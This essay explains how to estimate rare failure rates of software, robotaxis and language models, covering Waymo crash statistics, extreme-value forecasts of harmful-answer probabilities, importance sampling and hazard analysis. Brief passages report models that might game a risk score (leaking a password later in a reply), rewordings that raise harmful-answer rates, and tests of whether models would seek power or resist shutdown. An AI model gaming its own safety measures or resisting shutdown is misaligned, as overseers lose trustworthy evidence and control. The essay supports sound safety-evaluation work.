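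When a program fails a test, developers normally find the fault, fix it and test again. If the gaps between failures keep getting longer, extrapolating the trend could let them skip most of the testing. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an experimental program whose failure rate had fallen from 98% of inputs after the first fix to less than 0.1% after the sixth. On the fitted trend, engineers would have to remove 23 faults before the program was good enough, and testing would take about 340,000 years to reveal the 23rd. For five other programs, the wait for the last fault ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

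The faults that cause frequent failures show up first, so those that remain usually cause failures only rarely. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) cites a study of large IBM systems in which about a third of the faults would each show up roughly once in 5,000 years of running. It also reports that engineers needed nearly twelve times as much testing in total to raise a command and control system's average time between failures less than fourfold, from 289 seconds to 1,054.

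For safety-critical software, Littlewood is even more concerned that the last fix may have introduced a new fault, and that nothing in the earlier record limits how bad that fault could be. He therefore recommends treating a program as new after every fix and counting only the failure-free running since then. This rule is harsh for language models, because retraining a model to remove one error changes its behaviour in many places at once.

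Redundancy would also be a way around this problem, but only if the redundant versions failed independently. In one such design, three teams write separate versions of a program and the system uses the majority output, so it fails only if at least two versions are wrong about the same input. If each version fails independently once in a million runs, two fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. At one run per second, the system then has roughly a one in 100 million chance of failing in an hour. Butler and Finelli calculate that without independence, the chance could be anything from zero to about 1%.

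In the 1980s, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether versions of a program fail independently by running 27 versions on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independent programs would have done. A team would struggle to measure the rate of joint failures in its own system, because these are the rare events that take thousands of years to observe. Suppose each version fails once in 10,000 hours and two fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would most likely show no joint failures. An engineer who took this as proof of independence would calculate a failure rate more than 300 times too low.

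Littlewood and his colleague Lorenzo Strigini reached much the same conclusion in 1993 by asking what a reasonable person should believe after a clean test. Say an assessor begins with no idea of a program's failure rate and treats all values as equally likely. After t hours without a failure, the probability that the program survives another s hours is

t/(t + s).

A program that has run for a year without failing therefore has an even chance of running for another year without failing. A 95% chance would require 19 years without failure. Reducing the chance of failure in the next hour to one in a billion would require a billion hours without failure, or about 114,000 years.

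Other evidence can reduce the testing time needed, because in this model it counts as extra hours of testing. If the assessor needs a million hours and tests for 1,000, her other evidence must be equivalent to the remaining 999,000, so she would have been almost as confident without the test.

### Systems that are easy to test quickly

Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely. Their test times are so long partly because a flight-control computer handles ten or more inputs a second, so it must process at least 360,000 in ten hours without failing. A system that handles one input a day has far fewer chances to fail. If engineers can also run each test in a tenth of a second, the expected test time for the same one-in-a-billion requirement falls from 1.14 million years to 1.32 years, or to 16 days for a system that handles one input a month.

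A medical chatbot fits this description well. A patient may consult it 100 times a year, while a developer can run thousands of copies at once. If each answer takes ten seconds, 1,000 copies can produce 300 million answers in five weeks, so computing time is not the obstacle to such a test.

The remaining obstacle is judging the outputs. Butler and Finelli point out that testers have to determine whether each output is right, which often takes much longer than producing it. The software they had in mind had a specification to check against, but good doctors may disagree about the right answer to many medical questions. Real use does not solve the problem. A service with a million consultations a day reaches 300 million in ten months, but nobody examines most of the answers, and the developer may never learn that a patient died.

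A driverless car reacts to traffic many times a second, so the exception does not cover it. Simulation can speed up some of the testing. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes by human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% of the crashes when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence that the cars can handle situations that people are known to get wrong. It is much weaker evidence about mistakes that only software would make, because human crashes do not include them.

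### Waymo's miles

The best-known application of the rule of three to driving is *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles at the time. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a company would need

3 ÷ (1.09 per 100 million miles) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take more than twelve years. To know the death rate to within 20%, the company would need about 8.8 billion miles, because an estimate that precise requires about 96 deaths.

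The safety engineer Philip Koopman gives a similar figure in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*. He estimates that it takes about 300 million miles without a death to show an average of 100 million miles between fatal crashes. He adds that modern cars are much safer than the average car on the road, which is about twelve years old. When a company compares its new cars with all traffic, some of the safety advantage therefore comes from the vehicle rather than the software.

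Waymo's cars have now driven nearly as many driverless miles as RAND called for. In June, Waymo (2026) published an analysis of more than 220 million driverless miles up to the end of March. Even if there had been no deaths over that distance, the upper bound on the death rate would be about 1.4 per 100 million miles. By the end of June 2026 the total had reached 271.3 million miles, which would lower the bound to 1.1, practically the human rate in RAND's calculation.

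But people have died in crashes involving Waymo's cars. Waymo does not publish a separate count of fatal crashes because, it says, it has not yet driven far enough for a statistically meaningful comparison. News reports and crash filings show at least two such crashes within the 271.3 million miles. In January 2025, a Tesla driver in San Francisco ran into a line of stopped cars at 98 miles per hour and killed a person in one of them. *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?* (Miller, 2026) reports that the struck car then bumped an empty Waymo. In September 2025, according to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026), a motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo turning into a parking lot, was thrown in front of another car and died.

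There has been at least one more since. In August 2026 a car in Dallas hit a man and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026).

Two fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles is a rate of 0.7 per 100 million miles, but with so few events the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.1 to 2.7. The human rate is well inside that interval. The record on fatal crashes is therefore compatible with Waymo's cars being several times safer than human drivers or more than twice as dangerous.

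The comparison with the national rate of 1.09 is crude. That rate counts deaths on all roads, including freeways, while Waymo's analysis leaves freeways out. If two cars collide and one person dies, the national rate counts one death, but both cars have been in a fatal crash. Comparing Waymo's involvement in fatal crashes with national deaths per mile therefore makes Waymo look worse than it should. Leaving out crashes that the Waymo did not start would remove both of the deaths before July, but the human figure would then also have to leave out drivers who did nothing wrong.

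Injuries are much more common than deaths, so the evidence about them is better. Waymo compares its crashes up to June 2026 with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Its percentages imply roughly these counts:

| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
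| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Pedestrian injured | 93 | 7 | 93% |

The three serious crashes are strong evidence about serious injuries, though not about deaths, because human drivers would have had 58. Chance could plausibly produce three crashes if the true average were anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8, and even 8.8 would be 85% fewer than 58.

Luck is therefore unlikely to explain the difference, and the remaining doubts concern the comparison itself. People do not report all their crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury figure, using an estimate that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without this correction, the reduction would still be about 74%. Driverless cars also make some journeys empty, with no occupants who could be hurt. Waymo answers that airbags open whether or not the car is occupied, and the reduction in airbag crashes is just as large. A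 separate study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, by the reinsurer Swiss Re with Waymo, partly answers Koopman's point about new cars. Compared only with cars from the model years 2018 to 2021, Waymo had 90% fewer bodily injury claims.

Quartz reports that critics want more evaluations of Waymo from outside the company. The best so far is from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) uses federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024, excluding duplicates and scrapes that no ordinary driver would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. They had 76% fewer police-reportable crashes in Phoenix but only 35% fewer in San Francisco, and 4% more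 in Austin, where the sample was small.

IIHS made its own judgments in the study, but it had to rely on mileage that Waymo discloses voluntarily. Other companies do not disclose their mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates. Still, the study's 81% is very close to Waymo's own 82%, so Waymo's choice of method is unlikely to account for much of the result.

By contrast, the transportation research program at Hunter College and the advocacy group Open Plans found in a report that Waymo's rate of crashes with a death or serious injury was 1.5 times that of New York City's ride-hail drivers. Miller rejects the finding and points out that the San Francisco crash with the speeding Tesla was one of only three crashes behind it. Without that crash, the ratio would fall to 1. With so few crashes, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 4.4 because of chance alone. The comparison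 with ride-hail drivers is still reasonable, because professional drivers may well be safer than average, and Waymo acknowledges that it has no suitable public data on them.

Waymo can fairly claim that its cars have far fewer injury crashes than the average driver on the city streets where they operate, but its miles alone are not yet enough to show that they are involved in fewer deaths. The figures also do not show that the cars are safer than a sober and attentive driver, because nobody records how many miles such people drive. That comparison is closer to the one British law will require.

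### Conservative Bayesian inference

Testing is rarely the only evidence about a system. Its engineers also know how they built it and how similar systems have performed. Bayesian statistics can combine this prior evidence with test results, but it normally requires a complete prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and hardly anyone can honestly supply one.

Littlewood, Strigini and other researchers at City, University of London developed conservative Bayesian inference to deal with this. The assessor states only a belief she can defend, for instance that she is 90% sure the failure rate is below a certain figure. Many priors are consistent with that belief, and the method uses the one that leaves her least confident in the system after the test.

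Take the limit of one fatal error in 100 million consultations, and suppose the assessor is 90% sure before testing that the true rate is at most one in a billion. The least favourable prior puts the whole 90% at exactly one in a billion, the worst rate that her statement allows. It puts the other 10% just above the limit, since a system that is only slightly too dangerous has the best chance of passing unnoticed. After n consultations without a fatal error, her confidence that the system meets the limit is

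0.9e^(−n/10⁹) ÷ [0.9e^(−n/10⁹) + 0.1e^(−n/10⁸)].

This reaches 95% at about 83 million consultations instead of 300 million. In 2019 Xingyu Zhao, Strigini and colleagues applied this kind of reasoning to road tests of driverless cars. With the same 90% belief in a tenfold margin, RAND's figure of 275 million miles would fall to about 76 million.

How much testing this saves depends heavily on the prior belief. If the assessor is only 50% sure of the one-in-a-billion rate, she needs about 327 million clean consultations, more than the rule of three requires. The method is more useful for exposing this dependence than for reducing testing, because a developer who wants to test less must state what else it knows, and a critic can then ask for the evidence.

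For a trained model, that evidence is hard to find. An engineer may have good grounds for confidence in a new valve if thousands of similar valves have worked for decades. A new language model has no such history, and its developer cannot inspect it part by part. Few developers today could justify being 90% sure, before any large test, that a model's rate of fatal errors is at most one in a billion. The method is more useful where a simple, well-understood component limits what the model can do, for example by enforcing a fixed maximum dose.

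### Changed conditions, updates and shared causes

All these calculations assume that future use will be like the test. Littlewood stresses that a product's reliability depends on its environment, and that engineers cannot measure it in one environment and predict it for another. Suppose a chatbot completes 300 million test consultations in English without a fatal error. Then 1% of its users switch to a language in which it makes a fatal error once in 10,000 consultations. Its overall rate of fatal errors is now at least one in a million, a hundred times the limit.

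Waymo's comparison covers surface streets in cities with hardly any snow, so it provides little evidence about freeways or northern winters. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo that was not cleared for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge, where it stopped in the right lane. According to Understanding AI, an SUV trying to get around it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. The two passengers had only back pain. Waymo's rules exclude the crash from the comparison, both because it happened on a freeway and because nothing touched the Waymo. In November 2026, California ordered the company to suspend freeway driving after its cars drove through a construction zone and one tried to overtake a police car that was slowing traffic.

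Software updates cause a different difficulty, because passengers travel with the current version, and on Littlewood's strict rule its record starts from zero. Waymo adds up the miles of all its software versions and explains that dividing them would weaken the statistics. This is a sensible way to measure the service's record so far, but it doesn't isolate the current version. Waymo drives more than 4 million miles a week, so if it released new software every six weeks, each version would cover about 24 million miles. Even if a version caused no deaths, the upper bound on its death rate would be 12.5 per 100 million miles, more than ten times the human rate.

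Restarting testing from zero after every small change seems too strict, since most updates leave most of a car's behaviour unchanged. An assessor who was 95% confident in the old version, and is 90% sure that the new one is no worse, can be at least 85% confident in the new one. But she needs a reason to be 90% sure. The update that led Waymo's cars to pass stopped school buses looked like an improvement when the company released it, and driving more miles with the earlier software could not have revealed the flaw.

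The rule of three also requires the trials to be independent, and trials of many copies of one program are not. The imaginary fleet of 3,000 cars described earlier has a shared flaw that makes all of them misbehave on one morning in a hundred. After ten clean mornings the company has 30,000 clean car-mornings, and the rule seems to give an upper bound of 1 in 10,000. But the true rate is 1 in 100, and the fleet had a 90% chance of ten clean mornings in a row. The company has run only ten independent trials for this flaw, so the correct upper bound is about 26%. A chatbot developer makes the same mistake if it asks 3 million questions in 100 slightly different wordings each and counts them as 300 million independent trials.

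A real fleet seems to have failed in this way in April 2026. Robotaxis from Apollo Go, a service of the Chinese company Baidu, suddenly stopped all over Wuhan, some of them on freeways, and Understanding AI reports that several crashes appear to have followed. Two months earlier, Apollo Go had announced more than 118 million driverless miles. For a fault that can stop every car at once, the number of days the service had run would be a better measure of its experience than the number of miles.

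## Estimating rare failures of language models

Counting a language model's failures wastes information. The model normally chooses its words partly at random, so it can answer the same question differently each time. If a tester asks 1,000 questions once each and gets 1,000 good answers, the average failure rate could still be as high as 0.3% by the rule of three. But one of those questions might get a bad answer once in 50 tries and another once in a billion, and the tester can tell them apart by asking each one repeatedly.

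*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) builds a forecasting method on this idea. It defines a query's elicitation probability as the probability that a randomly drawn answer to it shows a particular unwanted behaviour. A tester can estimate this by asking the query many times and working out the share of bad answers. If the behaviour is one exact sentence, the tester can instead multiply the probabilities of the sentence's words, because a language model calculates a probability for every possible next word (strictly, for every word fragment). If a sentence has ten words and the model gives each a 10% chance of following the ones before it, the sentence has a probability of one in 10 billion. The tester gets that figure from a single run, whereas counting would take tens of billions of answers.

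### From single queries to a whole deployment

Suppose a service will receive n queries with failure probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ. Jones and colleagues use three measures of the danger:

- Worst-query risk is the largest of the n probabilities.
- Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose probability exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 50%.
- Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one bad answer if the service answers each query once, which is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

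If one of 10,000 queries has a 60% chance of failure and each of the others has a 1 in 100,000 chance, the worst-query risk is 60%, the behaviour frequency is 1 in 10,000 and the aggregate risk is 64%. Without that query, the worst-query risk falls to 1 in 100,000 and the behaviour frequency to zero, but the aggregate risk is still 9.5%.

Someone who wants dangerous instructions can keep using whichever query works best, so the worst query matters most for deliberate misuse. The aggregate risk is more informative for patients with ordinary questions, because they are not searching for failures.

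### Extending a line to deployment size

A large deployment will probably include queries that are worse than any in the test. Jones and colleagues estimate how much worse from the pattern among the worst test queries:

1. Measure the failure probability p of each of m test queries.
2. Convert each probability into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Rank the scores. Roughly 1 query in m + 1 should score above the highest, 2 in m + 1 above the second highest, and so on.
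4. Plot the logarithms of these shares against the scores and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores.
5. Extend the line to a share of 1 in n, read off the score and convert it back into a probability. This is the forecast of the worst-query risk among n queries.

The double logarithm looks forbidding, but a straight line on this plot has a simple meaning. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies the logarithm of the worst probability by the same factor. Suppose a test of 1,000 queries gives the first two rows of this table:

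| Share of queries that are worse | Failure probability | Its logarithm (base 10) | Score ψ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1 million | −6 | −2.63 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | −4 | −2.22 |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 1 in 460 | −2.67 | −1.81 |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 1 in 60 | −1.78 | −1.41 |

From one row to the next, the logarithm is multiplied by two thirds and the score rises by 0.41. If the tester had asked each of the 1,000 queries once, the model would almost certainly not have failed. Yet the worst of 100,000 queries is forecast to get a bad answer once in 60 tries.

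The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many independent draws tends towards one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel type, whose tail is straight on this plot. They justify this choice by analogy with the way language models improve with more training, so the main reason to trust the line is how accurate its predictions have been.

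The forecast also rests on little data. In a test of 900 queries, the ten highest scores cover shares of queries from about 1 in 90 to 1 in 900, which is one order of magnitude. A forecast for 90,000 queries extends the line by two more orders of magnitude.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tried the method on requests for help with 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances or procedures. They had a Claude model write 100,000 queries about each and mostly measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their tests of worst-query risk, some of which used only 100 queries, 72% of the forecasts were that close.

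A factor of ten is a wide margin, since a forecast of 1 in 1,000 would count as a success if the truth were 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000. The average error across the worst-query tests was 1.7 orders of magnitude. If 72% of forecasts were off by at most one order of magnitude, the others must have been off by at least 3.5 on average, a factor of more than 3,000. Many of these larger errors probably involved tiny probabilities, since the average gap between forecast and truth was below two percentage points.

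The forecasts were too low 34% of the time. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they give a developer false confidence. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten, was too low 72% of the time, with an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. The gap between the methods was wider for behaviour frequency, where the average error was 0.8 orders of magnitude for the line and 3.7 for the bell curve.

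In a more realistic test, the researchers sampled at least 100 answers to each query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for any that contained a key piece of dangerous information. The average error in worst-query risk was only 0.17 orders of magnitude. With a few hundred samples, the researchers could not measure probabilities below about 1 in 500, which left less room for large errors and made this test easier in one respect.

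They also gave a model 100,000 sets of standing instructions (for example, to act as a health assistant) and asked it multiple-choice questions about whether it would seek power or resist being switched off. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by five percentage points on average.

None of these tests went beyond a thousandfold increase in queries, and all of them drew the test and deployment queries from the same source. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to billions of queries but have not checked it at that scale.

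### Importance sampling

The forecast requires a failure probability for every test query. Computing the probability of one exact sentence is a shortcut, but it misses every other wording of a bad answer. Repeated sampling also catches those, but it is slow. If a bad answer appears once in 10,000 tries, a tester needs about a million answers to see 100 bad ones.

Importance sampling reduces this work. The tester draws answers from an altered version of the model that fails more often, and then corrects for the alteration. Suppose the query asks for the dose of a drug, and there are three possible answers:

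| Answer | Probability in the original | Probability in the altered version | Weight (original ÷ altered) | Expected number in 100 altered answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct dose | 99.99% | 50% | 2.0 | 50 |
| Ten times too high | 0.008% | 30% | 0.00027 | 30 |
| A hundred times too high | 0.002% | 20% | 0.0001 | 20 |

The tester adds up the weights of the wrong answers and divides by the number of answers drawn:

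(30 × 0.00027 + 20 × 0.0001) ÷ 100 ≈ 0.0001.

This is the original's true failure rate, 1 in 10,000. If luck produced 33 and 18 wrong answers instead of 30 and 20, the estimate would be only 6% too high. A hundred answers from the original would most likely have contained no errors.

A single run of this method will usually underestimate the error rate when the altered version makes some mistake much less often than the original does. Suppose the original also confuses the drug with another once in 10,000 tries, while the altered version does so once in 100,000. A hundred altered answers will almost certainly contain no such confusion, so the estimate will be about half the true rate. The method is still right on average, because the confusion carries a weight of 10 when it does appear.

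Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to the harmful requests on which Llama-3.1-8B had failed 1.6% of the time on one try and 74% of the time within 10,000 tries. Qwen2.5-7B had also failed 1.6% of the time on one try, but 64% of the time within 10,000. The two models would have looked equally safe in a test with one answer per request.

Sampling 10,000 answers to every request takes a lot of computation. Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to get similar estimates from 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and could estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers. They blended the altered version of the model with the original so that every answer the original might give remained possible, and they used a small share of the requests to choose the blend they expected to give the most stable estimates.

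The evidence that these estimates are accurate covers only fairly common failures. Angell and colleagues compared their estimates with 10,000 ordinary samples, and left out requests for which those samples contained no harmful answer. A failure with a probability of 1 in 10,000 appears about once in that many samples, so the comparison cannot check much smaller probabilities. One of their estimates, for Microsoft's Phi-4 model, is 5 in a trillion, which nobody could confirm by sampling. The method also requires access to the model's internal parameters, so outsiders cannot use it on most commercial models.

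### Choosing the queries

A failure probability applies only to one exact wording of a request. Angell and colleagues had another language model reword 309 of the requests 25 times each without changing the meaning. For one request, the most dangerous rewording raised the probability of a harmful answer from less than one in a million to 19%. They then used 30% of the rewordings to predict the worst results among the other 70%, and the predictions were good. But they split the rewordings at random, so almost every request had some wordings in both groups. Predicting the results of entirely new requests would be harder.

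Researchers can also apply importance sampling to queries instead of answers. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, fed random strings to three very small models and estimated how often each would produce a particular next word. The true rates, which they found by running more than 4 billion strings, lay between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. When each method was limited to about 65,000 runs, importance sampling gave the best estimates. Extrapolating from the models' internal activity came second, and ordinary sampling was nearly useless.

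But importance sampling has to find queries that cause the failure, which may be impossible even when the failure's probability is easy to work out. Wu and Hilton give the example of a program that scrambles its input into a seemingly random code. Nobody can find an input that produces a chosen code, yet the probability of that code is one divided by the number of possible codes. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that importance sampling often gave an estimate of zero for the rarest outputs in Wu and Hilton's test. Extrapolation tended to give estimates that were too high, which Parulekar and Liu consider better than estimates that are too low when auditing for catastrophic risks.

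Another method divides the search into stages. If one query in ten passes a first threshold of severity, and one in ten of those passes a higher one, the probability of passing both is one in 100. Six such stages reach one in a million. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimated how often models produce extremely long answers this way. The method doesn't require access to a model's internals, so they could apply it to GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. However, they generated their prompts with a mathematical formula, and they warn against reading the results as rates in real use.

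OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) instead describes a method based on real use, in which a new model responds in the context of realistic conversations before its release. The Decoder reports that OpenAI tested this on four GPT-5 models with about 1.3 million past conversations. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their predictions before they looked at data from actual use. The method largely solves the problem of unrealistic queries, but Eshra and colleagues point out that it loses precision when failures are very rare. Even if one model had given 1.3 million replies without a failure, the rule of three would exclude only failure rates above about 1 in 430,000.

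### When the test lacks a rare kind of query

Combining realistic queries with Jones and colleagues' line could get past that limit, but only for the kinds of query in the test. In the table of forecasts above, the worst of 100,000 queries had a predicted failure probability of 1 in 60. Suppose that 1 query in 10,000 is of a kind that gets a bad answer half the time. A test of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of containing none of these, in which case the forecast stays at 1 in 60. A deployment of 100,000 queries will contain about ten, so the true failure probability of the worst query is 1 in 2.

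*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) analyses this and other sources of error in the forecast. Chance differences between test sets usually push the forecast slightly too high. The true tail may curve away from the line in either direction. Leaving out a kind of query pushes the forecast too low.

To test the forecasts on real queries, they took prompts labelled toxic in a public collection of chatbot conversations and measured the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. They tested eleven models with 270 million to 32 billion parameters. For every model, the forecast was too low at some deployment sizes. At each model's worst size, the true risk was typically between 5 and 246 times the forecast, and forecasts were not consistently better or worse for larger models.

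These factors probably make the problem look worse than it would be for a careful developer. The tests used only 44 prompts, so the ten highest scores made up almost a quarter of the test, too large a share to represent an extreme tail. Jones and colleagues used at least 100. But larger tests do not remove the error. For one of the models, Schwarzer and Niekum also made forecasts from larger samples, each time for a deployment ten times the size of the test. The average forecast was too low with 1,000 prompts, about right with 5,000 and too high with 25,000. A developer therefore cannot correct the forecast by adding a fixed safety margin.

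### Training models to fail predictably

No method can forecast a model's rare failures from common queries alone if its behaviour on those queries carries little information about its behaviour on rare ones. Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model to make such forecasts more accurate. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of queries into a small simulated test and a large simulated deployment. They forecast the deployment's highest risks from the test, measure the forecast's error and adjust the model to reduce it.

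A model could become more predictable by becoming more dangerous, since a forecast that is too high becomes accurate if failures become more likely. In an early run that did not guard against this, the forecasts improved but the highest failure probability rose from about 11% to over 50%. Schwarzer and Niekum's main method therefore blocks any adjustment that would raise a query's risk score.

They tested it with a small model instructed never to reveal a password. They built the example so that dangerous prompts were usually missing from the test but present in deployment. Training cut the squared forecast error about 60-fold, and the typical forecast went from being off by a factor of more than 50 to about 2. Training the model directly to keep the password secret cut the squared error less than 6-fold. In a simulated maze with rare traps, the reduction was 14-fold, but ordinary training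 for performance did just as well.

The password result is of limited use because both kinds of training lowered the highest probability of a leak by about 40 orders of magnitude, and at that level nobody needs an accurate forecast. A version of the method that changes the model as little as possible is more relevant to a developer who wants to estimate a model's remaining risk. It cut the squared error by a factor of 4.4 in a harder password game and 3.2 on the toxic prompts, so the typical error, measured in orders of magnitude, roughly halved. The forecast improved for 33 of the 40 sets of toxic prompts.

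Schwarzer and Niekum trained no model with more than 8 billion parameters. Their first runs on real prompts also ruined the models, which answered most ordinary questions with asterisks. The forecasts for these broken models were still very accurate, so an accurate forecast does not show that a model is useful. A model may also learn to lower its risk score without becoming safer, for example by revealing the password later in its reply, where the score does not measure it. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this in 8,064 longer replies per model. The untrained model leaked the password in 388 replies and the trained model in none.

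### Wrong answers in medicine and law

Most of this research concerns harmful requests that a model should refuse. When a patient asks about a dose, or a tenant asks about an eviction notice, the failure is instead a factual error. The forecast suits these cases better in one way, because past questions are a better guide to future ones. Patients do not look for questions that the model will get wrong, while attackers change their queries until something works.

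Recognising a failure is a greater difficulty. Angell and colleagues estimated how often two models made things up, and importance sampling was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling. But they used only 20 questions, chosen because their wording encouraged made-up answers, and another language model judged the answers. With importance sampling, a judge's false alarms can greatly inflate the estimated failure rate. In the dose example, a correct answer from the altered version has a weight of 2. If the judge wrongly marks one of the 50 correct answers as an error, the estimate rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 50.

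*ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026) illustrates how unreliable AI judges can be. The study put 10,000 questions from eight fields, including biology, law and finance, to 21 openly available models and scored each answer from 0 for correct to 4 for confident invention. Pairs of AI judges agreed only weakly, with a coefficient of 0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement. Human experts reached 0.66 on a smaller sample.

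The same study tested a forecast for factual errors. Wang fitted a line to the severity of errors on easy questions and used it to predict the number of severe errors on hard ones. The predictions were too low for 17 of the 21 models and too high for none. Errors were generally more severe on hard questions, and the results on easy questions didn't show how much more severe they would be. The forecast extrapolates severity, whereas Jones and colleagues' method extrapolates each question's failure probability, but it failed for a similar reason. Wang's scale also measures how misleading an answer is rather than how much harm it does, and a mild error about a drug can do more harm than a wholly invented fact about history.

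Repeated sampling is less informative when a model has learned something false. It can reveal that a model that usually refuses a harmful request complies once in 10,000 tries. But a model that has learned the wrong interaction between two rare drugs may give the wrong answer almost every time. Testers will find that mistake only if they ask about those two drugs, and one answer will usually be enough. For such errors, testers would do better to use their budget for more questions than for more answers to each.

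The methods should carry over best to errors that a program can recognise. A developer could take thousands of dosing questions and calculate the probability that the model names ten times the correct dose, without any judge. For legal questions, it could sample many answers and look up every cited ruling in a database to see whether it exists. Omissions, the most common severe errors in the NOHARM study, are much harder to measure, because a tester has no exact sentence whose probability they could calculate.

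Developers can also test rare kinds of question separately. If 1 in 10,000 consultations is about a certain group of drugs, a random sample of 1,000 will probably include none. A developer can instead write 1,000 questions about those drugs and weight the resulting failure rate by their share of real use. This works only for kinds of question that somebody has thought of.

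## Designing systems so that an error does not become an accident

Even after careful testing, an AI system will make some severe errors, including kinds that nobody thought to test for. Safety engineers have long had the same problem with valves, pumps and relays. They assume that any part may fail, and they design the rest of the system so that nobody dies when it does.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, describe three ways to prevent accidents. Engineers can build a part so carefully that it hardly ever fails, catch a wrong result before it has any effect, or limit the damage from a failure, as when a faulty train stops. Safety-critical control software depends mainly on careful building, which works only because engineers understand almost completely how the software behaves. Bloomfield and Rushby think nobody can yet understand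 a trained model that well, so for AI they rely on catching errors and limiting the damage.

### Hazard analysis of a dosing assistant

Hazard analysis means finding out how a system could contribute to harm, ideally before anyone uses it. One could analyze, for example, a hospital program that reads a patient's record and proposes a dose whenever a doctor prescribes a drug. The doctor accepts or changes the dose, and a nurse gives it.

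The analysts start with the losses they want to prevent, here a patient's death or a serious permanent injury. They then list the hazards and look for outputs that would produce each one. Last, they choose barriers, which are measures that stop a hazard from arising or doing harm.

| Hazard | Unsafe output | Possible barrier |
|---|---|---|
| A patient is about to get far too much of a drug | 50 mg instead of 5 mg | A fixed maximum for each drug |
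| A patient is not getting a drug she urgently needs | No dose, or a tenth of the right one | An alarm if nobody has given the drug within an hour |
| A patient is about to get two drugs that are dangerous together | A normal dose that ignores her other medicine | A database of drug interactions |
| A patient is about to get someone else's dose | The right dose for the wrong record | A scan of the patient's wristband |

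The dose in the third row would be correct for most patients, so nobody could find that hazard by inspecting the program's outputs alone.

An older way to do the analysis is to trace component failures. In a fault tree, engineers put the accident at the top and work down to the failures that could cause it. For a tenfold overdose to reach the patient, the program must propose it, the fixed maximum must fail to block it and the doctor must overlook it, so engineers multiply the three probabilities. Where any one of several failures would be enough, they add the probabilities. *System Safety* points out that a tree makes it easy to spot a failure that can cause the accident by itself.

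Fault trees are much less useful when no component fails. Suppose nurses record the doses they have given at the end of each shift. At six o'clock a nurse gives a patient morphine. At seven a program that recommends doses reads a record that doesn't show it and proposes another full dose, and the patient stops breathing. The nurse followed the hospital's procedure, and the program worked as specified. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) attributes most computer-related accidents to requirements that left out some condition, and few to mistakes in the code.

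Nancy Leveson's alternative, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), looks for unsafe interactions. Analysts diagram who or what gives instructions to whom and what information comes back. For every instruction, they ask when it would be dangerous to give it, to leave it out, to give it too early or too late, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long. In the morphine case, the question about timing means the analyst must ask what information the program has about the last dose when it proposes the next one.

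Bloomfield and Rushby report that Jatho and colleagues applied STPA to a machine-learning system for monitoring prescriptions and found previously unrecognised hazards in how the system fitted into its social setting. But STPA gives no probabilities, so it is little help to a hospital that must choose between two barriers because it can afford only one. STPA and fault trees also both depend on the analysts' imagination. It is probably sensible to use STPA to find the dangerous situations and fault trees to compare the barriers.

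### Barriers in order of strength

A barrier is stronger the less it depends on somebody noticing the danger, so the strongest measure is to remove the hazard. Many hospitals no longer keep concentrated potassium chloride on ordinary wards, because injecting it undiluted can stop the heart. A nurse there will not find the drug at hand, even if a doctor or a program makes a mistake. The hospital could likewise avoid using the dosing assistant for the few drugs with which a tenfold error would kill, but patients who need those drugs would then lose any benefit the program brings.

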